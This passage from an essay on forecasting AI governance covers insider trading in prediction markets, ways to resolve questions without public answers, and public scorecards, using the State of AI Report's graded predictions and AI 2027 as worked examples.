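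The counterargument is that the information belongs to an employer, a government or a client who shared it in confidence. If staff can profit from what they hear in a safety review, companies will let fewer people attend and may also tell outside evaluators less. Platforms have moved towards this view. Kalshi has banned traders for using inside information, and Polymarket's rules now forbid trading on it.

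Insiders can also drive everyone else out of a market. Suppose an outsider correctly gives an event a 30% chance and offers to trade with anyone. If nobody knows more, the outsider can buy and sell Yes shares at 30 cents and break even. But suppose a fifth of the people who accept the offer already know the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. Those who know buy if the answer is Yes and sell if it is No. To break even, the outsider must charge 39 cents for a Yes share and pay no more than 22 cents for one. Ordinary traders then get bad prices. As they leave, insiders make up a larger share of those who remain, and the gap between the two prices widens.

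The known cases also make insider trading look more informative than it would be for hidden outcomes. All 13 accounts that bet on the browser opened in the 40 hours before the launch, so the public gained less than two days' notice of something OpenAI was about to announce. The alleged Google trades began in October, about two months before publication, but the engineer reportedly bet on the wrong person first and switched as the internal data changed.

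When an outcome may never become public, an insider's best bet can be No even if the event happened. In the earlier illustration, the market should trade at about 20 cents, the chance of a recorded Yes. An employee who knows that the event happened, but not whether it will come out, should buy until the price reaches 40 cents. One who also knows that managers have decided to keep it secret, leaving perhaps a 5% chance of a leak, should sell until the price falls to 5 cents. An observer who saw the price drop would conclude that the event probably hadn't happened.

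An employee who has bought Yes shares can also supply the leak. Polymarket forbids people to trade on events they could influence, but a resolver who reads an anonymous account of a shelved model cannot tell whether the source had bet on the question.

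## Settling questions that lack a public answer

Suppose forecasters predict whether Company X will apply the safeguards its framework requires before it releases its new model. Some of the company's staff will know the answer, and an outside evaluator may know it, but usually nobody publishes it. Forecasters can still be scored on this question or a closely related one, though each method has different drawbacks.

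### Asking whether someone will report it

The easiest method is to ask whether named sources will report the fact: "Will Reuters, the Associated Press or California's attorney general state by 31 December 2027 that Company X released a model without a safeguard its framework required?" A resolver can settle that in minutes. But the forecast is then the chance that a lapse both happens and is disclosed, so forecasters should publish it alongside their estimate of the chance that a lapse would be disclosed. Someone who gives the report an 8% chance and thinks 40% of such lapses are disclosed is implying a 20% chance of a lapse.

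The named source may refuse to speak. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a contract on the betting exchange TradeSports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it for national security reasons, so the contract resolved No. An official who knows about Company X's safeguards could be just as unwilling to talk, so the rules should name several sources, including some with no reason to keep quiet.

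The rules should also specify whether the source must state that the lapse happened or whether quoting a former employee who alleges it is enough. They should cover what happens if a source disappears, too. Metaculus looks for an equivalent source unless the question is explicitly about what that one source publishes.

### Using a proxy

A published audit is usually better evidence than a news story. Once Illinois's audits begin in 2028, a forecaster could ask whether the auditor's report on Company X describes a material deviation from the company's framework.

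This proxy's value depends on how often auditors miss real lapses and how often they report one where there was none. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a lapse, and an auditor would report 60% of real lapses and wrongly report a lapse in 5% of clean cases. A reported lapse would then raise the chance that one occurred to 84%, but a clean audit would lower it only to 15%.

An audit may also skip the release in question, and people with money at stake can influence a proxy. Polymarket traders once bet on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The count was the change in his account's total, so deleting tweets lowered it. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a livestream and offered more if he deleted tweets. He deleted some, and several traders made over $10,000. Company X could do something similar by weakening its framework before the audit.

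### Waiting for better evidence

Some evidence emerges years after the event. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal emails and test results, and governments open many archives on a schedule (in Britain, usually after 20 years). A question about a release in 2027 could therefore accept evidence until the end of 2031.

Forecasts can stay open until then, so that forecasters can update on each new audit or court filing. The scorekeeper should also save the forecasts that stood on the day of the release, because someone who moves to 99% after reading leaked emails in 2030 hasn't shown foresight.

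Waiting helps only if disclosure becomes more likely with time. In the earlier example, where an event had a 50% chance of happening and a 40% chance of becoming public if it did, the event had happened in 37.5% of the cases recorded as No. If four more years raised the chance of disclosure to 70%, that share would fall to 23%. If nobody sued and no archive opened in that time, the share would stay the same.

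The main drawback is slow feedback. A provisional verdict can help, and Metaculus allows something similar for elections, where a question can resolve on the first reports and be corrected if the final results differ. Organizers should pay any prize money only after the final verdict, or forecasters will try to predict the provisional one.

### Appointing a council

Sometimes people know what Company X did but disagree about whether it was enough, for example because its framework promised only "appropriate" security. A resolution council, a person or group named in the rules, can settle such disputes.

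The AI Forecasting Resolution Council, which Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber organised in 2019, was an early attempt to settle questions such as whether AI could have mastered a board game that nobody had trained it on. The organisers wanted at least five people with technical training in AI, from a range of organisations, to vote about once a quarter. The majority would decide, members wouldn't have to give reasons, and the verdicts would go into an open database as precedents.

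Sempere and colleagues at Arb Research rely much more on a council in the list of AI questions they wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. Several questions resolve to the council's "best estimate", including one on how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China "will probably not tell you directly", according to a note on that question. Metaculus turned part of the list into forecast questions.

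Metaculus normally lets only its own staff resolve questions, and its *Question writing* guidelines tell authors not to give that power to anyone else. It makes an exception for questions it thinks could be in the site's top 1% for impact, and appoints councils to resolve those.

For Company X, a good council might include someone who has tested frontier models, a lawyer who regularly reads compliance documents and someone experienced in resolving forecasting questions. The rules should exclude anyone who has recently worked for, invested in or taken money from the company or a rival, and should bar members from forecasting on the question. Because the field is small, these rules may leave few candidates.

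Forecasters also need to know the council's standard of evidence, because they are predicting its verdict. If members find a lapse only when they are nearly certain, many real lapses will resolve as No. The council could instead resolve the question to a probability. If it thinks a lapse was 70% likely, each forecaster's Brier score is the squared difference between their forecast and 0.7.

A council can judge only from the facts it has. Sempere and colleagues concede that on one of their own questions, about the risk from very large training runs, a council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. Adding members doesn't solve this. If five members are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time, but if all five rely on the same misleading report, the majority is no more accurate than a single member.

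### Letting a resolver see private evidence

A confidential resolver would examine Company X's release checklist, its test logs and any exceptions its managers approved, but publish only a verdict. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that a company will sometimes give outsiders this kind of access.

The two sides should sign the agreement before the release, since a company that can choose later will give the resolver access only when it expects a good result. The company could keep trade secrets out of the published verdict but couldn't block or change the verdict. "Access refused" should be a possible verdict, because otherwise the company could void the question by refusing access whenever the answer would embarrass it.

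Outsiders would have to trust the resolver's verdict. A second resolver could recheck some cases without knowing the first one's conclusions, although a company that hid a file from one would probably hide it from both. A resolver would also know things that traders would pay for, so the agreement should ban resolvers from betting or tipping off others.

Checking every release would be expensive, but the resolver could check a random sample instead. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that scoring rules still reward honesty if there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. Forecasters could submit probabilities for twenty releases, and the resolver could then draw two at random and investigate and score only those. The forecasters would still have a reason to be honest about all twenty.

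### Scoring forecasters against each other

If nobody will ever learn the answer, an organiser can score forecasters on how well they predict one another. In *reciprocal scoring*, the organiser splits skilled forecasters into two groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. If forecasters all expect the other group to try hard to find the truth, they can best predict its median by doing the same.

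*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast the answers to ten questions, on topics including the weather and oil prices, that would all be resolved within a month. One group could win prizes for accuracy and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no reward for accuracy. The matching group was about as accurate as the accuracy group, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

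The test conditions favoured the method. Lehmann notes that participants had to predict the forecasts of superforecasters, which they could expect to be close to the truth, instead of those of people like themselves. There was also plenty of public evidence on the questions. With Company X, an employee who knew that a safeguard was missing would have to ignore this and guess what the uninformed group would say. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. That works for a fact published in an obscure article, but not for one that only three managers know.

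Skill at predicting other forecasters may also be weak evidence of accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament on existential risk that used this skill as a stand-in for long-run accuracy. The superforecasters who were best at it put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst put it at 7%. The best may have understood the arguments better, but people tend to assume that others think as they do, so those with typical views would have had an advantage even if the typical view was wrong.

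*Peer prediction* scores people's reports of what they observed by how well each report predicts someone else's. If two evaluators independently inspected Company X's safeguards and one reported that a safeguard was missing, the other should be more likely to report the same. But everyone can agree to always report that the safeguard was applied, and be paid at least as well as for honest answers. Gao and colleagues tested a simple version in 2014, in which online workers played repeatedly and could see the payment for each combination of answers. The workers soon settled on false answers that earned them more, and were less truthful than workers paid a flat fee.

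In the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. People earn points for accurate predictions and for giving answers that are more common than the group predicted. If the group predicted that 15% of Company X's engineers would say a safeguard was missing, and 30% did, those engineers would score well. The method needs a large group, but few people may know about any particular safeguard.

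The method's record is hard to interpret, because most experimenters told people that honesty would maximise their reward but didn't explain the scoring formula. That message seems to work. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when no money was at stake, but 47% after hearing the message, close to the 44% that others actually gave. This result doesn't show that the formula itself works, however. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind, concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business.

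Results from methods like these are easy to misreport. This happened with the LEAP survey's 23% for rapid AI progress, which was a predicted share of the panel's votes, not a probability. titotal points out that even the report's footnote wrongly described the figure as the probability that panellists would choose that answer. The corrected text says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress has been rapid.

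Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defended asking about the panel, arguing that it separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what the expert thinks colleagues will say. But an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal proposes asking for the probability of the event directly, without scoring it, and then adding questions about the panel that can be scored. A survey about Company X could ask "How likely is it that the company applied the safeguards?" as the unscored question and "How likely is it that most of this panel will say so in 2030?" as the scored one.

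### Correcting for undisclosed lapses

*Surrogate scoring* adjusts forecasters' scores for known errors in the public record. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a formula that works with any proper score. Let *a* be the chance that the record says No when the truth is Yes, and *b* the chance that it says Yes when the truth is No. Let S(Yes) and S(No) be the scores the forecast would get for each true answer. Then

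Score if the record says Yes = [(1 − *b*) × S(Yes) − *a* × S(No)] ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

Score if the record says No = [(1 − *a*) × S(No) − *b* × S(Yes)] ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

Applying this to Company X requires reversing the question so that Yes means the company left out a required safeguard. If 40% of lapses become public and nobody reports a false one, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0. With the Brier score, a forecast of *p* then gets [(1 − *p*)² − 0.6*p*²] ÷ 0.4 after a recorded Yes and *p*² after a recorded No. The table assumes a 50% true chance of a lapse, so the recorded answer is Yes 20% of the time.

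| Forecast | Corrected score if the record says Yes | Corrected score if the record says No | Expected score, corrected | Expected score, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The correction shifts the better expected score from the forecaster who says 20% to the one who says 50%, and it makes both expected scores what they would be if every lapse were public. But luck matters more, since a single recorded Yes gives the forecaster who says 20% a penalty of 1.54. Telling the two forecasters apart takes about four times as many questions as it would with a complete record.

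The correction fails if the 40% is a guess. Suppose the scorekeeper assumes 40% but only 20% of lapses become public. The forecast with the best expected score is then 25%, although the true chance of a lapse is 50%. If 80% become public, the best forecast is 100%. In general, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true chance multiplied by the real disclosure rate and divided by the assumed one, capped at 100%.

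Liu and Chen can also estimate the error rates from how often two or three people give the same answer to a question. This requires their mistakes to be independent, but people who all rely on the same public record will miss the same hidden lapses. *Replication Markets* used a related method, and its team acknowledged that without verified answers they couldn't claim much about whether the method had found the best experts. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a simpler version with the same weakness, *proxy scoring*, which treats a number calculated from other people's forecasts as the outcome.

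A confidential resolver who checks releases at random could measure the disclosure rate directly. If the resolver found ten lapses and four were already public, the estimate would be 40%. With so few cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%.

### Voiding the question or resolving it as No

When a question reaches its deadline without an answer, the resolver usually has to choose between resolving it No and voiding it. Metaculus labels a voided question "Ambiguous" if nobody can tell what happened and "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question isn't. It doesn't score either kind.

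Voiding only the unclear cases can bias a record as badly as recording them as No. If 50 of 100 releases have a lapse, the true rate is 50%. In this example, 20 of the lapses become public, and in five of the releases without a lapse, the company opens its files and proves that it applied every safeguard. The other 75 cases are unclear. If the resolver records them as No, 20 of the 100 questions resolve Yes, and a forecast of 20% has the best expected score. If the resolver voids them, 20 of the remaining 25 questions resolve Yes, and the best forecast is 80%. Both forecasts are 30 percentage points away from the true rate.

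The bias arises because the resolver voids 90% of the clean cases but only 60% of the lapses. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the Manifold user dreev illustrates the problem with a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas. Its creator bets heavily on Yes, collects if aliens come, and otherwise starts an argument about what "aliens" meant and has the market voided. dreev suggests that voiding may be fair if it was equally likely whatever the true answer was. A random draw of cases meets that condition, but a rule of voiding questions whose answers can't be found rarely does.

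If no report of a lapse has appeared, resolving the question as No is accurate when the question is about whether a report will appear. If the question is about whether a lapse occurred, No is a reasonable default only when a lapse would have been hard to hide.

### Choosing a method

Use the first of these that fits:

1. If the facts are public and people disagree about what they mean, appoint a council.
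2. If a lapse would almost certainly come out within a few years, ask about the lapse, allow time for late evidence and resolve as No if none appears.
3. If the company will agree before the release to open its files, use a confidential resolver, and choose cases by lottery if there are too many to check.
4. If a published audit would change your estimate substantially, ask what the audit will say.
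5. Otherwise, ask whether a named source will report a lapse, and publish your estimate of the chance of disclosure beside the forecast.

Surrogate scoring is suitable only when somebody has measured the disclosure rate. Scores based on other people's answers should stay separate from scores based on events.

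## Keeping a scorecard

A *scorecard* is a dated public record of forecasts, with their wording, probabilities, outcomes, evidence and scores. Its main purpose is to stop forecasters from making their past forecasts seem better than they were, whether deliberately or because they have forgotten what they said.

### The life of an entry

An entry dates from the day the forecaster publishes it, and its question, deadline and resolution criteria do not change after that. The forecaster also saves copies of the sources behind the question in a public archive. If the forecast has to stay private at first, the forecaster can publish a cryptographic hash of the file (a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character) and release the file later.

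The forecaster adds each new probability below the old ones, with a date and a reason. Clarifications of the rules need dates too, because earlier forecasts may have relied on a different reading. If a clarification would change what the question means, the forecaster should open a new entry and let the old one resolve under its original wording. After the deadline, the resolver adds the verdict, the evidence and the score. Corrections go in a log that leaves the original mistake visible.

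The deadline in the sample entry below is real, but the forecasts, saved copies, dispute and correction are invented. Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. More than six weeks after the deadline, the department still hadn't released it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

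| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the US Commerce Department publish its evaluation of state AI laws by 11:59 pm Washington time on 11 March 2026? |
| Published | 15 December 2025 |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if the department's website or the Federal Register carries an evaluation that names at least one state law as onerous. Drafts, leaks and speeches don't count. |
| Resolver | A colleague who made no forecast on this question |
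| Saved copies | 15 December: the executive order. 12 March: the department's AI pages and a Federal Register search. |
| Forecasts | 15 December: 60%, because the order sets a firm date. 2 February: 35%, because more than half the time has gone and nothing has appeared. 9 March: 10%, because very little time remains. |
| Verdict | No, 12 March 2026. Neither source carried an evaluation. |
| Score | Average Brier score over 87 days: 0.25. Final forecast alone: 0.01. |
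| Dispute | 14 March: a reader argued that officials had finished the evaluation privately. The resolver rejected this because the question asks about publication. |
| Correction | 16 March: the entry first gave the score as 0.01, which covered only the final forecast. |

The average score is no better than a forecaster would get by saying 50% throughout. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a big institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will follow through within three months "almost invariably" resolve No. A forecaster with several entries like this one would learn to start well below 60% on such questions.

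### Why nothing may be deleted

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events an 80% chance each, and 30 of them happen. The average Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than always saying 50%. If the forecaster quietly removes 10 of the 20 misses, 30 of the remaining 40 events happened, or 75%, which is close to the stated 80%. The Brier score falls to 0.19. Nobody who saw only those 40 entries could tell that the forecaster was badly overconfident. Voided and withdrawn forecasts should therefore stay on the list, with the reason beside each one.

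A selective list can mislead even when every item on it is accurate. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists ten hits and one partial, a 91% hit rate, compared with 48% for the full record. The page also gives the full totals and points readers to the misses, but someone who copies the list without the totals will mislead others.

Selection can also happen before anyone publishes a forecast. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of many people's predictions, found that the predictions mostly overestimated advances in AI capabilities, but it cautions that people who expect impressive near-term progress are more likely to make notable predictions about it. A team can limit this problem by deciding in advance how it will choose questions, such as by forecasting every AI bill that a congressional committee schedules for a vote.

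### The State of AI Report's 69 verdicts

The State of AI Report has one of the longest public forecasting records in the field. It grades each prediction a year later as a hit, a partial or a miss, and gives a one-line reason. It promises never to edit the wording after publication or quietly revise a verdict, and anyone can download the whole dataset. Of the 69 predictions graded from the 2018 to 2025 reports, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

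The October 2026 verdicts added a partial in policy, and a hit, a partial and a miss in geopolitics. With half credit for partials, policy fell from 67% to 64% and geopolitics rose from 38% to 43%, with seven predictions now scored in each. These scores depend heavily on how much credit partials get. The 14 predictions include five hits, five partials and four misses, so the combined score is 36% with no credit for partials, 54% with half credit and 71% with full credit.

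The State of AI Report defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for example because the right event happened at the wrong size. Its scorecard also uses the label in other situations. A 2023 prediction that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election received a partial with the note "Not yet, but there's still time." A 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate received one because it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this."

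The same thing happened with a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 midterm or governors' elections. State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* noted in July that data centres had been a central issue in Virginia's 2025 race for governor. But *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) published its new verdicts on 8 October, less than four weeks before the midterms, and graded this prediction "partial". A scorecard with separate labels would have marked both election forecasts "pending" and voided the one about deep learning.

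Publishing the reasons for each grade lets outsiders dispute it. In 2021, the report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. The report scored this as a hit, although the model it cited reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. Under the report's own definition, a prediction earns a partial if a model approaches the threshold but doesn't cross it. A 2023 prediction said that a large AI company would acquire a chip company. The 2024 slides changed the wording to "acquires or builds" and counted the prediction as a hit. This broke the rule against editing, though the report disclosed the change.

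The online scorecard doesn't show whether a verdict has changed. In October 2025, Mowshowitz's *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* listed the verdicts on the previous year's predictions as five Yes and five No. The scorecard now lists two of the five No verdicts as partial, including the one on a prediction that early enforcement of the EU's AI Act would be softer than expected. Mowshowitz may have counted partials as No, but readers have to find the 2025 slides to be sure. A dated history beside each verdict would let them check on the scorecard itself.

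The open predictions also vary in how precisely they are worded. A resolver could easily check one for 2027, that a US state will pass a law requiring businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents. Another says only "AGI 2027," with no criteria for deciding whether it came true.

### What half credit does

Half credit rewards forecasters for attaching an unlikely consequence to a likely event. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of leading to some dramatic result. The full prediction has only a 9% chance of coming true. But if the event alone earns half credit, the forecaster can expect a score of almost 50%.

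In *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) argues for keeping every part of a compound prediction, because grading then tests "the actual claim rather than a looser thematic match". This is a good reason not to drop the difficult half when grading. Forecasting the event and the consequence separately, each with its own probability, would be better still.

The State of AI Report gives no probabilities, but Mowshowitz asked two AI models for probabilities when the 2025 predictions came out. The table shows how those answers scored against the October 2026 verdicts.

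| Treatment of a partial | Average Brier score, Claude Sonnet | Average Brier score, GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As a miss (outcome 0) | 0.126 | 0.162 |
| As half a hit (outcome 0.5) | 0.116 | 0.100 |

Sonnet did better if partials count as misses, and GPT-5 Pro did better if they count as half. Ten questions are too few to show which model is the better forecaster, but the example shows that the rule for partials can decide which one scores higher. The rule can also decide whether a forecaster looks too pessimistic. Sonnet's probabilities added up to 2.5 expected hits, which is close to the actual total of two if partials count as misses, but far below the total of 4.5 if they count as half.

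Probabilities also show which hits were impressive. The models put the chance of a Chinese lab topping a major leaderboard at 60% or 74%, but the chance of a major lab returning to open models to win over the US administration at only 25% or 22%. The report scored both as hits, with equal credit.

### A prediction about the Supreme Court

The 2025 State of AI Report predicted that Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. This prediction is a useful test because the report's website explained in July 2026 how it would be graded. A hit required the Supreme Court to rule against the order or its key applications. Injunctions from lower courts alone "would argue for a partial", and the prediction would be a miss if the government's lawsuits succeeded or never reached the Court in time.

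The published reason for October's partial verdict doesn't mention a lower-court injunction, so under the July rules the verdict should have been a miss.

There is a case for the partial verdict. Trump issued an order aimed at state AI laws and the ruling didn't follow, which fits the general definition of a partial, and the July page had already called the prediction "partially resolved". But the verdict rests on the more generous of two standards. Changing it to a miss would leave the overall score at 57% after rounding but lower the policy score from 64% to 57%.

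Even the first half of the prediction is open to argument. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains in a commentary that presidents generally can't override state laws by order and that this order didn't claim to. But the investment firm Radical Ventures published a blog post stating that the same order "bans states from implementing any AI regulations at all".

The litigation fits the prediction poorly too. The AI company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. On 24 April 2026, the federal government asked to join the case and the court agreed the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department alleges that Colorado's law violates the Equal Protection Clause. If Colorado won at the Supreme Court, the Court would have upheld a state law, which is not the same as finding Trump's order unconstitutional.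 The July page's phrase "key applications" might cover such a ruling, but the original wording doesn't. Jenner & Block noticed that the department's statement didn't mention the task force Trump's order created, so even the link between the order and the case is an inference.

Traders on Manifold's *SOAI#10* were betting on the authors' verdict, but the market's shorter wording left out the Supreme Court. The wording was probably a paraphrase, since the anonymous *Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (2025), posted three days after the report, already mentions the Court. The market's probability was 19% in October 2025 and 82% in April 2026, after Trump signed the order.

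Traders mostly commented on how the authors would grade themselves. One argued that "someone who words this prediction in the terms Air Street Capital did" would probably grade it Yes, but the wording probably wasn't that of Air Street Capital, Benaich's firm. The market had no rule for a partial grade, so someone who had bought Yes at 81 would gain 19 if a partial grade counted as Yes, lose 31 if the market settled at 50, and lose all 81 if it counted as No.

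Other markets also depend on self-grading. The rules of Manifold's *10 x State of AI Report 2024 Predictions about 2025* allowed Yes, No or N/A. Manifold's *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common* resolves according to a Forbes columnist's verdict on his own prediction, "even if I or others disagree with his decision". Anyone whose verdicts settle bets should state the criteria for each grade in advance and stick to them.

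### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

AI 2027 is a scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027. To grade it, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario, where 100% means progress is on schedule and 50% means it is half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace on measurable predictions at about 65%, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%.

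The result depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their 15 predictions into categories before averaging, which gave figures from 58% to 66%. Without the categories, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They preferred categories because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central. This was reasonable, and they disclosed the alternatives, but the choice of method can change the result by up to 26 points. Forecasters should commit to an averaging method when they publish their forecasts.

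They also had an error in their published curve for how long a coding task AI would be able to complete. They reported that progress was at 66% of the pace of the published curve and 104% of the pace of a corrected one. A scorecard should base the official score on the published curve and put the corrected one in the log. Otherwise, forecasters could improve their scores by finding convenient errors after seeing the results.

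Pace is a good measure for trends. A company's revenue or a benchmark score usually changes gradually, so a forecast can get the timing wrong and still describe the right path. For example, the scenario predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. The scenario also predicted a best score of 85% on a coding benchmark in mid-2025, and the actual best was 74.5%. Measuring pace uses more of this information than marking the first prediction right and the second wrong.

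Pace works badly for laws, because a bill can't be partly a law and most bills never pass. Suppose a scenario had a federal AI law passing after 12 months and Congress passed one after 18. The pace would be 67%, but nobody could calculate it until the law passed. Before then, they would know only an upper limit, which would fall every day. It's better to give the probability that a law will pass by each of several deadlines. Pace could still be useful for parts of governance that accumulate, such as the number of states with frontier AI laws or the number of people a regulator employs to test models.

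### A record of 141 legal predictions

A record can also account for how specific each prediction was. *Legal AI Predictions 2025 for the U.S.*, from the Laboratory of Law and Artificial Intelligence at Universidad Panamericana in Mexico, covers 141 predictions by 68 people. The laboratory judged 78 correct, 42 partly correct and 21 incorrect. The average accuracy was 6.4 out of 10, the average specificity 3.1 out of 5, and the overall weighted score 6.1.

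The laboratory describes the weighted score as "accuracy × specificity", but it can't be a simple product. Multiplying the two averages gives about 20 out of a possible 50, or 4 out of 10. The 6.1 looks more like an average of accuracy weighted by specificity. If so, the more specific predictions were slightly less accurate, since the weighting lowered the average from 6.4.

The difference matters because a weighted average doesn't penalise someone who is always vague. If all of a person's predictions had a specificity of 1 and came true, the equal weights would cancel out and the score would be 10 out of 10. With a simple product, it would be 2. Neither method measures difficulty, and a very specific prediction can still be easy.

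Predictions about AI regulation got the highest weighted score of any category, at 7.4, while copyright got 4.7 and the courts 5.2. Predictions of inaction probably explain part of the regulation score. The laboratory credits that score to three kinds of prediction: that Congress wouldn't act, that Trump would revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, and that states would keep regulating. It gives no count for each, so the share due to inaction is unclear. But a forecaster could have done well on all three by assuming that Congress would stay deadlocked, Trump would do what he had promised, and states would continue as before.

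Predictions of this kind were common at the time. In the National Law Review's *What to Expect in 2025*, a collection of expert predictions, one contributor expected Congress to leave copyright disputes to the courts and Trump to keep his campaign promise to revoke Biden's order. Such predictions are worth recording because a client might need to know them, but they aren't evidence of unusual skill. A scorecard can test for skill by including an imaginary forecaster who always predicts that current policy will continue, and comparing everyone else's scores with that forecaster's.

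### Who should grade the forecasts

Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant, which helps when the wording is loose but also makes it easier to grade too generously. Some are strict, though. Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who praised the State of AI Report for grading its 2024 predictions harshly and thought it could have claimed seven or eight out of ten instead of five. The verdicts on image recognition and the Supreme Court were too generous, so the grading as a whole seems more inconsistent than steadily biased.

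Outsiders have less reason to score a forecast leniently, but they can score it well only if it was clear. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* could compare survey forecasts directly with benchmark results. On one coding test, for example, the median forecast was 88% and the actual score was 81%. Even then, the comparison depended on companies publishing the results. Epoch AI points out that labs may prefer not to report high scores on a hacking benchmark because they would attract scrutiny.

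Some forecasters now ask AI to grade them. Taylor-Watt graded his 2024 predictions himself, but for *AI predictions 2025 report card* he asked three AI assistants to grade his 2025 predictions. ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 to a prediction that Google would consolidate its lead in AI video and "lead the pack" in building virtual worlds. That score is an opinion about a vague claim, and a different assistant or prompt could produce a different score.

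Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch tested a much more careful system. AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from news stories and company forecasts. Other agents checked whether each question was clear, worthwhile and possible to resolve. This filtering and the removal of duplicates left 1,499 questions. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro later looked up each answer, and one running Claude Opus 4.5 settled the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

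The expert who resolved a hundred of these questions by hand found four errors. The system had recorded one false Yes and one false No, and had failed to void two questions. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Across all 1,499 questions, that would mean about 73 wrong resolutions, though plausibly as few as 24 or as many as 147.

They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed voiding (interval 1.1% to 8.4%), about half of Metaculus's historical rate. However, expert forecasters who rated a set of 149 questions beforehand judged 12 of them, or 8%, so ambiguous or flawed that they probably couldn't be resolved. The agents' advantage over human question writers may therefore be smaller than it looks.

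The errors are likely to be more common on a governance scorecard. The agents struggled with databases that require filling in a search form, and with obscure events that didn't happen. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list under particular orders. The Gemini agents got it wrong because a lack of search results was little evidence of what was on the list. Many questions about regulators pose the same problem. The Gemini agents would also have voided none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

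Automation saves the most work on large sets of questions. Checking an answer by hand took 13 minutes on average, so checking all 1,499 answers would take about 325 hours. But a team with 60 questions a year would need only 13 hours. At that scale, AI agents are more useful for finding evidence than for deciding the verdict.

### A routine for a small team

Three people could run a scorecard of 60 questions a year. Each forecasts on 40 questions and resolves the other 20, so nobody grades their own forecasts.

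1. **When a question opens**, someone other than its author tries to misread it. The team then publishes the entry and archives its sources.
2. **Every week**, one person checks which deadlines are coming up and saves any page that may change.
3. **Every month**, forecasters update or reconfirm each open forecast, with a one-line reason for any change.
4. **Within a week of a deadline**, the resolver asks an AI agent to look for evidence on both sides, opens the primary source and writes the verdict. If the evidence isn't due yet, the entry stays pending.
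5. **Every three months**, the team draws six resolved entries at random, and a member who didn't resolve them grades them again without seeing the verdicts. It publishes how often the two verdicts differ. At 13 minutes each, this adds about five hours a year.
6. **Every January**, the team publishes a file with every entry, including the void and pending ones. It compares each forecaster's score with that of the imaginary forecaster who expects no change, and fixes the rule for choosing the next year's questions.

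A team that runs short of time should stop adding questions but continue to resolve the open ones. If it abandons them, readers can't tell whether it was too busy or the forecasts were going badly.
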